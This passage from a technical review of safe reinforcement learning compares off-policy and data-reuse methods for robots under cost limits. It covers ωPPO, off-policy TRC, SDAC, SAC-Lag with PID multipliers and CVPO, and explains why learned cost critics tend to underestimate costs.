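where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never take the same action. For each old policy, the bound takes the state in which this distance is largest. Moving a bell curve by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.04. If that is the average over the window and γ is 0.99, the penalty is about 32 R_max, while the discounted reward of a whole episode cannot exceed 100 R_max.

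This penalty does not depend on the next policy, so the only way to keep it small is to keep the policies in the window close together. For ωPPO-BH, the corresponding penalty is a sum over the window instead of an average. There is also a penalty for differences in the states that the policies visited, and neither penalty can shrink as the window grows.

More data can mean more updates or larger mini-batches, and Montenegro and colleagues tested both. In the first setting, they kept the mini-batch size fixed, so a window of four iterations meant four times as many updates, each with a quarter as much fresh data. They also ran ordinary PPO with four times as many epochs on its fresh batch, to separate the effect of old data from that of more updates. In the second setting, they kept the number of mini-batches fixed and made each one four times as large, so the number of updates and the amount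 of fresh data in each stayed the same as in PPO. The table shows the average final reward over ten runs on three of the tasks.

| Method | Iterations of data | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 2,430 | 2,530 | 4,330 |
| PPO, 2 times the epochs | 1 | 2,510 | 2,790 | 4,500 |
| PPO, 4 times the epochs | 1 | 682 | 1,190 | 4,840 |
| PPO, 8 times the epochs | 1 | 392 | 415 | 3,940 |
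| ωPPO-U, fixed mini-batch size | 2 | 3,350 | 3,240 | 5,560 |
| ωPPO-U, fixed mini-batch size | 4 | 3,740 | 3,220 | 5,960 |
| ωPPO-U, fixed mini-batch size | 8 | 3,650 | 2,130 | 5,870 |
| ωPPO-U, fixed number of mini-batches | 4 | 2,820 | 2,810 | 5,760 |
| ωPPO-BH, fixed mini-batch size | 4 | 3,230 | 3,110 | 6,170 |
| ωPPO-BH, fixed number of mini-batches | 4 | 3,810 | 2,920 | 5,780 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, using data from four iterations raised the reward from 2,430 to 3,740 at a fixed mini-batch size. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, about ±440 and ±550, do not overlap. With the same number of updates but only fresh data, PPO's reward fell to 682. Doubling the epochs did little damage on these three tasks, and performance on HalfCheetah never collapsed. Where extra epochs did cause a collapse, the same number of updates on a mixture of old and new batches usually worked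 well, so the old data itself helped.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, reusing two iterations of data raised the reward from 2,530 to 3,240, but reusing eight reduced it to 2,130, below ordinary PPO. With eight iterations, the algorithm made 2,560 updates per batch instead of 320, and only 8 of the 64 samples in each mini-batch were fresh. Montenegro and colleagues suspect a combination of stale advantages, too little fresh data, and policies that had drifted too far apart. When they fixed the number of mini-batches, eight iterations gave a reward of 2,750 with ordinary weights and 2,910 with the balance heuristic, which suggests that the extra updates caused much of the drop in reward.

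Neither weighting method was consistently better. With ordinary weights, PPO clips more samples as they age, which reduces their influence. The balance heuristic keeps more old samples within the clipping range, but PPO may then clip some fresh data before the first update. Reuse mostly improved final reward, and it consistently sped up early learning only on Reacher and Ant.

None of these tasks has a cost constraint, so the study does not show whether a safe method would stay within its cost limit with four iterations of data. PPO-Lagrangian measures cost once per batch, so with a fixed mini-batch size and Hopper's settings, a window of four would raise the number of policy updates per measurement from 320 to 1,280. Fixing the number of mini-batches instead would avoid this problem.

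### Clipping a cost

PPO's clipping also needs a change before it can apply to cost. For reward, PPO takes the smaller of the weighted advantage and its clipped version. The result is never larger than the unclipped surrogate, so PPO underestimates improvements in reward, which is the cautious choice. For cost, the cautious choice is to overestimate, so a separate cost term needs the larger of the two:

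max(wA_c, clip(w, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)A_c)

Suppose a dangerous action has a cost advantage of 2 and has become 50 per cent more likely, so its weight is 1.5. The unclipped value is 3.0, and with κ = 0.2 the clipped value is 2.4. The maximum is 3.0, which falls as the weight falls. Taking the minimum would underestimate the cost and remove the gradient that makes the action less likely, because the clipped value stays at 2.4 when the weight changes slightly. If the weight has already fallen to 0.5, the maximum is the clipped value, 1.6, and reducing the weight further does not lower it.

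With a fresh batch, every weight starts at 1, so wrongly taking the minimum for the cost term has no effect until the policy has moved. In an old batch, many weights start outside the clipping range, and the minimum would remove the gradient for some of the most dangerous actions from the first update. PPO-Lagrangian usually avoids this problem because it subtracts λA_c from the reward advantage before clipping, so the minimum gives a conservative estimate of the combined objective. Even with a conservative surrogate, the true cost can be higher than estimated if the new policy reaches different states.

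### A trust region around the replay buffer

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) applies single-step weights directly to a cost constraint. Its method, off-policy TRC, limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average cost, and the method becomes an off-policy version of CPO.

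Three policies are involved: μ collected the old data, π is the current policy, and π′ is a candidate for the next one. The first surrogate predicts the candidate's average discounted cost:

J_c(π′) ≈ J_c(π) + E[(π′(a|s) / μ(a|s)) · A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The first term comes from a fresh batch collected by π. Only the second term, the predicted change, uses old data from the replay buffer, a store of past transitions. A second surrogate has the same form and predicts the average squared cost, with γ² in place of γ. Together they give the standard deviation, and if episode costs follow a bell curve, the CVaR is

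J_c + k × (standard deviation), with k about 1.65 for α = 0.125.

The bell-curve assumption can underestimate the cost of the worst episodes. The policy in the first section's example has a cost of 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 160 in the tenth. Its average cost is 25 and the standard deviation is 45, so the formula gives an average of about 99 over the worst eighth of episodes, when the true average is 130.

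The fresh first term makes the surrogate much safer to use with old data. Kim and Oh proved that its error is at most proportional to the product of the candidate's distances from the buffer's policy and from the current policy. If the policy does not change, the error is zero, however old the buffer is. The penalty for stale advantages in ωPPO lacks this property. The bound is still loose. With both distances at 0.04, γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 0.1, it allows an error of about 6 in the average cost, more than twice the discounted limit of 2.5. It also assumes exact advantages, which the method has to learn from data.

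As in CPO, the algorithm replaces the theoretical penalty with a trust region, but here the region shrinks as the buffer diverges from the current policy. With δ = 0.001, an update can use all of δ if the buffer matches the current policy. If the KL divergence between them is 0.001, the update can use only about 0.0004, and if it is 0.01, less than 0.0001. The policy then changes more slowly until more recent data fill the buffer.

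Kim and Oh updated the policy every 1,000 steps, using a sample of 5,000 steps from a buffer of 50,000, with larger samples and buffers on harder tasks. CPO originally used batches of at least 50,000 steps. Across two locomotion tasks, three Safety Gym tasks and a simulated wheeled robot called Jackal, the off-policy methods had the fewest total violations and the highest scores. The score was total reward divided by one plus the number of violations, so it strongly favours safe policies. The cost signal also rose gradually as the robot approached a hazard, which makes learning easier than the usual signal of 0 or 1. In ten test episodes with a real Jackal robot, neither off-policy TRC nor its on-policy predecessor had any failures. The off-policy version's advantage was in training efficiency.

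Two further tests show what the old data contributed. When the researchers fed old data to the on-policy method as if they were fresh, violations increased, so the corrected surrogates were necessary. They then varied the amount of data on the Point robot's goal task:

| Setting | Total violations in training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 samples per update | 85,211 | 17.1 |
| 5,000 samples per update | 45,238 | 14.6 |
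| 10,000 samples per update | 27,951 | 14.6 |
| Buffer of 20,000 steps | 52,788 | 14.9 |
| Buffer of 50,000 steps | 45,238 | 14.6 |
| Buffer of 100,000 steps | 45,731 | 15.1 |

On this task, increasing the number of recent samples used in each update from 2,000 to 10,000 removed two-thirds of the violations, because the agent could estimate more accurately which changes would reduce cost. It also reduced the reward by 15 per cent. Extending the buffer beyond 50,000 steps made almost no difference.

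### Replacing the weights with a critic

Even single-step weights become unreliable when the buffer's policies are very different from the current one. SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic), the successor to off-policy TRC, removes these weights from the policy update. For each stored state, it draws a new action from the candidate policy and uses a learned critic to predict that action's cost. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) notes that the critic version is mathematically equivalent to the weighted one. On MuJoCo tasks without constraints, the critic version earned higher reward, probably because the weights had high variance.

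The equivalence holds only if the critic is accurate. An importance weight applies to an action that the robot took, whereas SDAC relies on the critic to evaluate actions that may not be in the buffer. The states still come from the old policies in both versions.

SDAC's critic predicts a distribution of future costs as a set of quantiles, from which the method calculates the mean and standard deviation. Training this critic also requires importance weights. Its targets combine the costs recorded over many steps with the critic's own later predictions, and the recorded costs need a product of weights because μ chose the actions. A trace-decay factor keeps the product from growing too large by reducing the influence of each further step. At a decay of 0.97, the squared influence falls by about 6 per cent per step, which more than offsets the 1 per cent growth in E[w²] from the steering example.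 If the policies were more than a quarter of a standard deviation apart, however, E[w²] would grow faster than the decay could offset.

Kim and colleagues found that a higher decay factor, which gives recorded costs more influence, led to fewer violations but less reward on the Point robot's goal task. They attribute the drop in violations to less bias in the cost estimates and the drop in reward to more variance.

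With a constraint on the worst quarter of outcomes, SDAC stayed within the limit on each of four Safety Gym tasks and had 1.78 times fewer violations on average than the next-best method. With a constraint on the average cost, it exceeded the limit on the Car robot's button task. SDAC was generally safer than off-policy TRC, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to the distributional critic. On walking robots with three constraints, SDAC satisfied all of them in about half as many steps as the next-best method, but part of that gain came from a new way of correcting several violated constraints at once.

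## How do replay-buffer methods handle a cost limit?

Most off-policy safe methods don't use importance weights. They keep up to a million past steps in a replay buffer, train a cost critic on random samples from it, and use the critic's predictions to update the policy. A single step can then contribute to hundreds of updates, but enforcing the cost limit depends on how accurate the critic is, and often on which old states are in the buffer.

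### SAC-Lag step by step

SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains a policy network (the actor) alongside critics that estimate future reward. SAC also gives the actor a small bonus for keeping its actions random, which helps exploration.

The agent stores every step in the buffer as a transition (s, a, r, c, s′), where s′ is the next state. It then draws a random batch and updates the critics, the actor and λ in turn. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) used batches of 256 from a buffer of up to a million transitions.

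For each transition in the batch, the cost critic's target is

y_c = c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where a′ is a new action that the current policy draws in state s′. A gradient step then moves Q_c(s, a) towards y_c. Suppose a step near a hazard had no cost, but the critic predicts a future cost of 2.0 from the next state. At γ = 0.99 the target is 1.98, so a prediction of 1.5 for the current step would rise. Using the critic's own predictions as part of the target is known as bootstrapping. It lets information about a collision spread backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it.

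SAC calculates the target with a second copy of the critic, which moves only 0.5 per cent of the way towards the main critic at each update, so the target changes slowly. The reward critics learn in the same way. SAC trains two of them and uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimating reward, whereas SAC-Lag normally has only one cost critic.

Next, the actor draws a new action in each stored state, and the update changes the network to increase the average of

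Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a),

plus the bonus for randomness. This step doesn't use the recorded actions, rewards or costs. It uses only the stored states and the critics' predictions.

Finally, the multiplier changes according to the critic's average prediction over the same states:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average Q_c − d)),

where d is the discounted limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this form of update in CAL, the method with the fewest training violations in the road intersection test, though CAL deliberately raises its cost estimates.

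TD3-Lag follows the same steps but uses Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) as its base method. TD3's actor outputs a single action for each state instead of a probability distribution over actions, so the agent explores by adding noise to that action.

### Why a transition stays usable

Importance weights correct for the old policy's choice of actions. The cost critic doesn't need this correction for action a, because Q_c(s, a) predicts the cost given that the robot takes a in state s. The environment then determines the immediate cost c and the next state s′, whichever policy chose a. The target also needs a next action, which the current policy chooses, so the calculation doesn't use the old policy's probabilities.

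A target that covers two recorded steps includes a second action that the old policy chose, so SDAC's multi-step targets need importance weights.

One-step transitions remain usable however much the policy changes. With a full buffer of a million transitions, batches of 256 and one update per environment step, the agent samples each transition 256 times on average before deleting it, whereas PPO with ten epochs uses each step ten times. If a serious collision happens once in 100,000 steps, the buffer holds about ten collisions and about one batch in 390 contains one, so the critic can keep learning from them without the robot crashing again.

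### Where distribution shift returns

The critics learn only from recorded actions, but the updates also use their predictions for new ones. Suppose the robot has always passed a certain pillar on the left. The buffer contains no data on passing it on the right, so the critics' predictions for that action are guesses based on similar situations. The actor update shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to favour actions for which these guesses are too optimistic. The buffer will contain no evidence of the error until the robot tries the action. The next section covers the resulting bias towards low cost estimates.

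Even with a perfect critic, the average over a batch can be misleading, because the states in the batch come from old policies. Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, or about 2.5 after discounting. Under the current policy, the predicted future cost is 6 in an area full of hazards and 1 everywhere else. The table shows two possible buffers.

| | Old policies more dangerous | Old policies safer |
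|---|---|---|
| Buffer states in the crowded area | 40% | 5% |
| Average Q_c over the buffer | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| Current policy's time in the crowded area | 2% | 40% |
| Average Q_c over the states it visits | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Its actual cost per episode | about 11 | about 30 |

In the first case, early policies often entered the crowded area. The current policy has learned to avoid it and has a cost of only 11, but the buffer average is above 2.5, so λ rises and the policy becomes needlessly cautious. In the second case, the policy has found a shortcut through the crowded area that older policies rarely used. Its cost is over the limit, yet λ falls. The second error is more dangerous, and it happens just as the robot is learning a riskier behaviour.

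New data correct the average slowly in a large buffer. For four of their eight tasks, Liu, Zhang and Cong trained for a million steps, which was also the buffer's capacity. Nothing was deleted, so at the end half of the buffer came from the first half of training. A smaller buffer would match the current policy more closely, but it would also discard records of rare accidents sooner.

The mismatch harms the actor update less because, with λ fixed, the best action in one state doesn't depend on how often other states appear in the batch. These frequencies matter only when one network can't fit all the states well.

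The cost limit also applies to whole episodes from the start state, while a buffer average covers states from every stage of an episode. This changes the timing error in the discounted limit. The discounted cost from the start state gives far too much weight to 25 hazard contacts in the first 25 steps. But the average of Q_c over all the states the policy visits is only about 0.3, because so few of them come before the contacts. A robot that starts next to a hazard could therefore exceed the episode limit while λ falls to zero.

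### Predicted or measured cost?

An off-policy method can avoid some of these errors by updating λ with measured costs. OmniSafe (2023), a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, does this in its version of SAC-Lag. After updating the networks, it applies the usual update to λ using the average cost of recent training episodes, without using the cost critic. OmniSafe uses the same rule for TD3-Lag.

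In the second case in the table, the measured cost would be about 30 and λ would correctly rise. As in PPO-Lagrangian, the limit also needs no conversion to a discounted one. However, a run with one robot and 1,000-step episodes produces only one measurement per 1,000 steps, so with one actor update per step, the policy changes 1,000 times between measurements.

Updating λ from measured cost fixes only part of the problem, because the actor in OmniSafe still relies on the cost critic. Suppose the critic predicts half the true cost everywhere. With the critic-based rule, λ stops rising when the prediction falls to 2.5, which corresponds to a true cost of about 50 per episode. With the measured rule, λ keeps rising until the true cost falls to 25, and a λ twice as large compensates for the critic's error. But if the critic predicts the same cost for a dangerous action and a safe one, no value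 of λ can steer the actor toward the safe one.

The name SAC-Lag therefore refers to two different algorithms. Liu, Zhang and Cong define it with the critic-based rule, but they ran their SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag baselines with OmniSafe's code and default settings, so those baselines probably used measured costs instead.

### PID control of the multiplier

Liu, Zhang and Cong explain that even with accurate costs, the policy's cost can oscillate around the limit, because λ falls once the policy is safe and optimizing for reward then pushes the cost back over the limit.

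Liu and colleagues credit Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with treating this as a control problem. Their remedy is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which engineers also use in thermostats and cruise control. If e is the current cost minus the limit, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past and current e) + K_D·(latest rise in cost)),

where K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed weights. The middle term is essentially the ordinary multiplier, which accumulates past violations. The first term responds to the size of the current violation, and the last responds to a rising cost before the violation has had time to accumulate.

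For example, suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 30 to 40, and the accumulated excess is 115. With K_I = 0.01 and both other weights at 0.02, the proportional term is 0.30, the integral term is 1.15 and the derivative term is 0.20, so λ is 1.65. With the integral term alone, it would be 1.15. When the cost returns to 25, the extra 0.50 disappears immediately, but the integral term starts to fall only when the cost drops below the limit.

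Liu, Zhang and Cong compared both kinds of multiplier on five speed-limit tasks and three navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. They trained each method five times and tested every policy for 100 episodes.

| Method | Tasks with average cost over 25 | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 4 of 8 | 195 |
| SAC-PID | 3 of 8 | 34 |
| TD3-Lag | 3 of 8 | 73 |
| TD3-PID | 2 of 8 | 32 |

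PID control greatly reduced the worst average cost but didn't make either method reliably safe. SAC-Lag's average cost of 195 on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 389, almost exactly what one run with a cost near 975 and four runs near zero would produce. The average therefore probably reflects one run in which the multiplier failed to keep the robot below the speed limit, rather than a moderate violation in every run.

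The advantage also became less consistent under a tighter limit. On the Hopper task with a limit of 5, PID control cut TD3-Lag's cost from 390 to 79 but raised SAC-Lag's from 33 to 58.

SGPC, which Liu, Zhang and Cong propose in the same paper, is meant to stop the swings by continuing to pull the actor towards safer actions after it becomes safe. When the critic predicts too much cost for the actor's chosen action, SGPC tests small random changes to that action and pulls the actor towards one with a lower predicted cost. A second multiplier controls the strength of this pull and never decreases. The SAC and TD3 versions of SGPC both averaged costs below 16 on all eight tasks, and the SAC version's reward was competitive with the baselines. But the pull depends on the same cost critic, so it cannot help where the critic predicts a low cost for a dangerous action.

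### How many updates per step?

The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. At a ratio of 1 with batches of 256, the agent samples 256 stored transitions for each new one. At a ratio of 20 it samples 5,120, which may be more than the buffer contains early in training. A higher ratio lets the agent learn more from each environment step without more risk to the robot, but it takes more computation.

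Making 20 updates per environment step instead of one brings the critic closer to its targets, so its predictions keep up better with the changing policy. However, the extra updates provide no information about actions the robot hasn't tried. Bootstrapping can spread an error at an untried action to many earlier states, and the actor has 20 updates to move towards that error before the next step of real data arrives.

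Wu and colleagues tested update-to-data ratios of 1, 10 and 20 on Hopper and on a Point robot's button task. For SAC with PID control and two other off-policy methods, a higher ratio improved reward but not constraint satisfaction. CAL, which estimates costs more cautiously, could use high ratios without this problem. It normally ran at 20, but at 10 for the humanoid and 40 for HalfCheetah.

One likely reason for the difference between reward and cost is that a reward critic is useful as long as it ranks the actions correctly. If it overestimates every action by 50, the actor still chooses the same one. The critic-based rule adjusts λ by comparing the predicted cost with a fixed limit, so even a small error can change whether λ rises or falls. The test recorded reward and cost but not the critics' errors, so it doesn't directly establish the cause.

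### Constrained Variational Policy Optimization

In SAC-Lag, the actor follows gradients from both critics while λ changes the balance between them. Liu and colleagues argue that this can make training unstable. Their alternative, Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), first calculates what the policy should do in each stored state and then trains the network to imitate it. The two stages are named after those of the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

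The first stage, the E-step, draws a batch of states from the buffer and samples several actions for each state from the current policy. The critics predict the reward and cost of every action. CVPO then solves for new action probabilities q(a|s) that maximise the average predicted reward while keeping the average predicted cost within d and the KL divergence from the current policy within δ.

This is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Reward and cost are both linear in the probabilities, and the trust region is convex. CPO has to approximate its version of the problem because it searches over the parameters of a neural network, whereas the E-step chooses the probabilities directly. The solution is

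q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / τ).

This has the same form as the ideal policy in FOCOPS, with critics in place of advantages. But FOCOPS fixes the temperature τ in advance and adjusts λ using measured cost. CVPO finds both for each batch by minimising

λd + τδ + τ · E_s[log E_a[exp((Q_r − λQ_c) / τ)]],

where E_s averages over the states in the batch and E_a over actions from the current policy. There are only two unknowns, however many states and actions the batch contains.

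Suppose a robot has a hazard in front of it and the policy gives equal probability to three actions. Their average cost is 2.67, slightly over a discounted limit of 2.5. With τ = 2, a multiplier of 0.7 brings the average down to 2.5:

| Action | Q_r | Q_c | Current probability | Probability after the E-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the hazard | 10 | 6 | 33% | 28% |
| Pass close to it | 8 | 2 | 33% | 41% |
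| Take a wide detour | 6 | 0 | 33% | 31% |

CVPO applies the cost limit to the average over the batch, so a state with no safe action can exceed the limit if other states have low enough costs to offset it.

The second stage, the M-step, trains the policy network to reproduce these probabilities. It maximises the average of log π(a|s), weighting each sampled action by q(a|s). This is ordinary supervised learning with the E-step's probabilities as targets, and no gradient passes through either critic. A second trust region keeps the new policy close to the old one.

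The network may not be able to reproduce q exactly. Suppose the E-step assigns high probability to passing a pillar on either side, but the policy draws its steering angle from a single bell curve. The closest fit would be centred between these two options, where the robot hits the pillar. Limiting the size of the M-step reduces this risk, because the policy can change only a little before it is re-evaluated in the next E-step.

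Liu and colleagues prove that if the current policy is within the cost limit and the M-step's trust region is smaller than the E-step's, the next E-step always has a solution that meets the limit, even after a bad M-step. They also prove a bound on the new policy's cost, similar to CPO's. With the numbers from the earlier CPO example, this bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 150, compared with 140 for CPO, so it is no more useful in practice. Both results assume accurate critics.

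CVPO also has SAC-Lag's problem with buffer states. Its theory requires states from the new policy, but the practical algorithm uses a batch from the buffer instead. In the second case in the earlier table, the average predicted cost would be well under the limit, so the E-step would allow more risk even though the policy was already too dangerous. CVPO recalculates λ for each batch, so it doesn't have to wait for a multiplier to build up. But the calculation doesn't use measured cost, so repeated violations cannot raise λ if the critic fails to predict them.

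### CVPO's results, then and now

When Liu and colleagues introduced CVPO in 2022, they trained Point and Car robots on five tasks that involved driving in a circle between two boundaries, reaching goals, or pressing buttons among moving obstacles. They ran each method with ten random seeds. The off-policy baselines were SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag, all with PID multipliers.

On-policy methods ended training with better constraint satisfaction than the off-policy baselines, so at that time replay buffers saved data but made the trained policies clearly less safe. CVPO satisfied the limit better than these baselines, and its reward was still high, comparable to that of TRPO without any cost limit. In the last fifth of training, CVPO's cost was under the limit at least three-quarters of the time. When the researchers removed the trust region from the M-step, the policy overfitted to individual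 batches, exceeded the limit on the Car robot's button task, and earned less reward on two other tasks.

These experiments used the simplified tasks described earlier. In their 2026 comparison, Liu, Zhang and Cong ran CVPO on the official Safety-Gymnasium versions. Its average cost was within the limit of 25 on seven of the eight tasks and 25.1 on the eighth, a better record than SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag or their PID versions had. However, its reward on the humanoid was about 3,000, roughly half that of the other four methods. In tests on four tasks with a limit of 15, its cost was 24.6 on the ant and 17.8 on the Point robot's goal task.

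CVPO is also slower to run because it must sample and evaluate many actions in each state. Wu and colleagues call this its main weakness, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation.

Separating the two stages also lets an agent solve the same problem for several cost limits, because the limit enters the E-step as a single number. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train one policy that takes the limit as an input. A few policies collect data under different limits. Critics, which also take the limit as an input, estimate reward and cost for the limits in between. The agent can then adapt to a new limit without collecting more data if the critics' estimates for that limit are accurate.

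## Why do learned cost estimates come out too low?

A cost critic makes errors in both directions, but its underestimates have more influence on training because the actor update shifts the policy toward actions with low predicted cost. These can include actions whose cost the critic has underestimated as well as safe ones. As a result, the critic systematically predicts less cost than the policy incurs, an error called cost underestimation.

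### Choosing among noisy predictions

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions in some state, and each would lead to a future cost of exactly 5. The critic's prediction for each action has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but a policy that picks the action with the lowest prediction picks the one whose cost the critic underestimates most, and that prediction averages about 3.46.

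If the cost limit is 4, every action's true cost exceeds the limit, but the lowest predicted cost is below it about 82 per cent of the time. With a step size of 0.01, λ falls by about 0.005 on average, when the true cost would have raised it by 0.01. The next policy update then gives cost less weight.

Wu and colleagues state the general rule for errors ε that average zero:

E[min over a of (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a)

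The gap is largest when no action is clearly the safest, such as in the middle of a crowded area. If one of the ten actions were clearly safer, with a true cost of 1, the policy would choose it about 98 per cent of the time, and the lowest prediction would average 0.99.

The bias also depends on λ, the weight the actor gives to predicted cost relative to predicted reward. If all ten actions have the same true reward, and the reward predictions are as noisy as the cost predictions, the chosen action's predicted cost is too low by 1.09 on average at λ = 1 and by 1.46 at λ = 3. At λ = 0 the actor ignores cost, so selection adds no bias. When λ rises in response to violations, the bias grows.

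Real actors follow the critic's gradient a short way rather than comparing ten separate actions. Neighbouring actions tend to have similar errors, which weakens the underestimation. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt an argument from TD3 to show that a small enough gradient step still leaves the new policy's cost underestimated. The argument assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of the policy that an update using the true costs would have produced.

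### How the error spreads

Bootstrapping passes the error to earlier states. If the prediction for the next state is 3.46 instead of 5, the target for a cost-free step is 3.43 instead of 4.95. The target for the step before that then uses the lower value, and selection at each state can add more error.

Small errors can add up to a large one. If selection lowers the prediction by only 0.02 in every state, the total bias B grows until B = 0.02 + γB, which gives 2.0 at γ = 0.99. A policy with a true discounted cost of 4.5 would then appear to meet the limit of 2.5, even though it would make 45 hazard contacts per episode against a limit of 25.

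Gao and colleagues point out that overestimates spread less because the policy avoids actions with high predicted cost, so those predictions rarely enter a target. When the robot tries an action whose predicted cost is too low, it incurs the real cost and stores a transition that corrects the critic. The policy may then move to another underestimated action, so each correction can require another collision. An action whose predicted cost is too high may never be tried, so that error can last, but it reduces reward rather than safety.

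Old data make the errors larger, which Wu and colleagues attribute to distribution shift. In the ten-action example, doubling the standard deviation of the errors to 2 reduces the lowest prediction from 3.46 to 1.92 on average.

A single unfamiliar action can cause most of this underestimation. Suppose the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for nine of the actions and 3 for the tenth, unfamiliar one. The policy will choose the tenth about 46 per cent of the time, and the lowest prediction will average about 3.65. Choosing the lowest prediction therefore steers the policy towards the actions with the least data.

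### Why cost needs more accuracy than reward

Learned reward estimates come out too high for a similar reason, since the actor favours actions whose reward the critic overestimates. This error does less harm because a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas the critic-based rule for λ compares predicted cost with a fixed limit.

If a policy has a true discounted cost of 2.6, the limit is 2.5 and the critic predicts 0.2 too little for every action, the critic ranks the actions perfectly but predicts a cost of 2.4. This 8 per cent error makes λ fall when it should rise.

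As λ falls, the policy takes more risks until its predicted cost reaches 2.5, at which point its true cost is 2.7, or 27 contacts per episode. A constant bias in effect raises the limit by the size of the bias, so cost doesn't grow indefinitely. A small, steady error therefore causes only a small final violation. Wu and colleagues' warning that a slight error can make λ completely wrong still applies to individual updates. The danger is greater when the bias is large or changes during training, as it does when selection grows stronger with λ.

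Discounting makes errors look smaller than they are. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps per episode, an error of 1 in the critic's output corresponds to ten hazard contacts per episode. The discounted limit in the navigation tasks of Li and colleagues is about 1, so that error would be as large as the limit.

Overestimation can also move λ in the wrong direction. If the true cost is 2.4 and the prediction is 2.6, λ rises and the policy gives up reward unnecessarily. Some researchers have designed their critics mainly to prevent this. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains two cost critics and uses the lower prediction in their targets, as TD3 does for reward. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a regularisation term to its cost critic to stop it from overestimating future risk.

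Taking the lower of two predictions counteracts the selection effect for reward but adds to it for cost. If the predictions have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the lower one is 0.56 too low on average, even before the policy selects anything.

### When most steps have no cost

The selection effect can occur even if the critic's predictions are right on average. With sparse costs, the predictions may be too low from the start.

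In the navigation tasks, a policy exactly at the limit of 25 contacts in 1,000 steps incurs a cost on 2.5 per cent of its transitions, so a batch of 256 contains about six transitions with a cost. A newly initialised network usually predicts values near zero, which is too low for any policy that hits hazards. The predictions can rise only as bootstrapping carries information about contacts back to earlier states. At γ = 0.99, if contacts are evenly spread, about 37 per cent of a state's discounted cost comes from contacts more than 100 steps later.

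A cost equal to the robot's speed avoids much of this difficulty, because nearly every transition contains a signal. Wu and colleagues tested a critic that deliberately adds a margin to its cost estimate. Early in training, the raised estimate was above the true cost on Hopper, as intended, where the cost was speed, but not on the Point robot's button task. They attribute the button-task result to sparse costs.

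Li and colleagues also found that cost estimates in navigation were too low early in training, when both training and test costs exceeded the limit, even though all the off-policy methods they compared use some form of cautious cost estimate. At the very start of these runs, the main cause is probably an undertrained critic rather than selection. In their own method, λ begins at 0.001, so predicted cost has almost no effect on the actor's updates until the critic predicts a violation.

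They conclude that underestimation is the "major bottleneck" in tasks with sparse costs, and that how the agent explores matters less. Part of their evidence is that changing the exploration rule made little difference in navigation. But their rule differs from the simpler one mainly when reward and cost conflict. That rarely happened in these tasks, so the rule had little chance to help. The early bias and the violations that accompanied it are better evidence.

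However, sparse costs don't always produce low estimates. CAL deliberately raises its cost estimates, and Li and colleagues found that high update-to-data ratios quickly made it too cautious when costs were 0 or 1, so they ran it with one update per environment step. With so few informative transitions, the critic can greatly overestimate or underestimate costs, and the training method affects which error prevails.

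### Measuring the bias

To measure the bias, researchers pause training, run the current policy for many episodes and calculate each episode's discounted cost. The bias is the critic's prediction minus the average of these costs, so a negative value means underestimation. The predictions should use the same starting states and discount factor as the episodes.

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag on the Point robot's button task and on Hopper, using 100 test episodes for each measurement. They found that it severely underestimated costs and satisfied the constraints poorly. The cost on Hopper was speed, which is not a sparse signal, so sparse signals can't be the only cause of underestimation.

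These measurements take a lot of data. If the discounted cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.5, a fifth of the discounted limit of 2.5. On Hopper, 100 full episodes would take 100,000 steps, while the whole training run in this test was about 150,000. Test episodes also incur real costs. The method works well for diagnosing an algorithm in a simulator, but checking the critic this way after every few updates would be impractical on a physical robot.

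The curves also don't show how much of the violation the bias causes. A critic that predicts zero everywhere has a bias equal to minus the true cost, so a more dangerous policy shows a larger bias. Low estimates and high costs would therefore tend to appear together even if the low estimates didn't cause the high costs. The argument that they do rests mainly on how the critic-based rule works, since it lowers λ when the critic's prediction is below the limit, even if the true cost is above it.

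### Fresh data don't remove it

On-policy methods also underestimate cost. Gao and colleagues tested CPO and an on-policy method with a PID-controlled multiplier, using the average cost over 1,000 episodes as the true cost. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated it across the environments tested.

The value network makes errors even with fresh batches, and whenever the policy has to reduce cost, it moves towards actions with low cost estimates. Replay buffers can therefore increase the bias, but they are not its only source.

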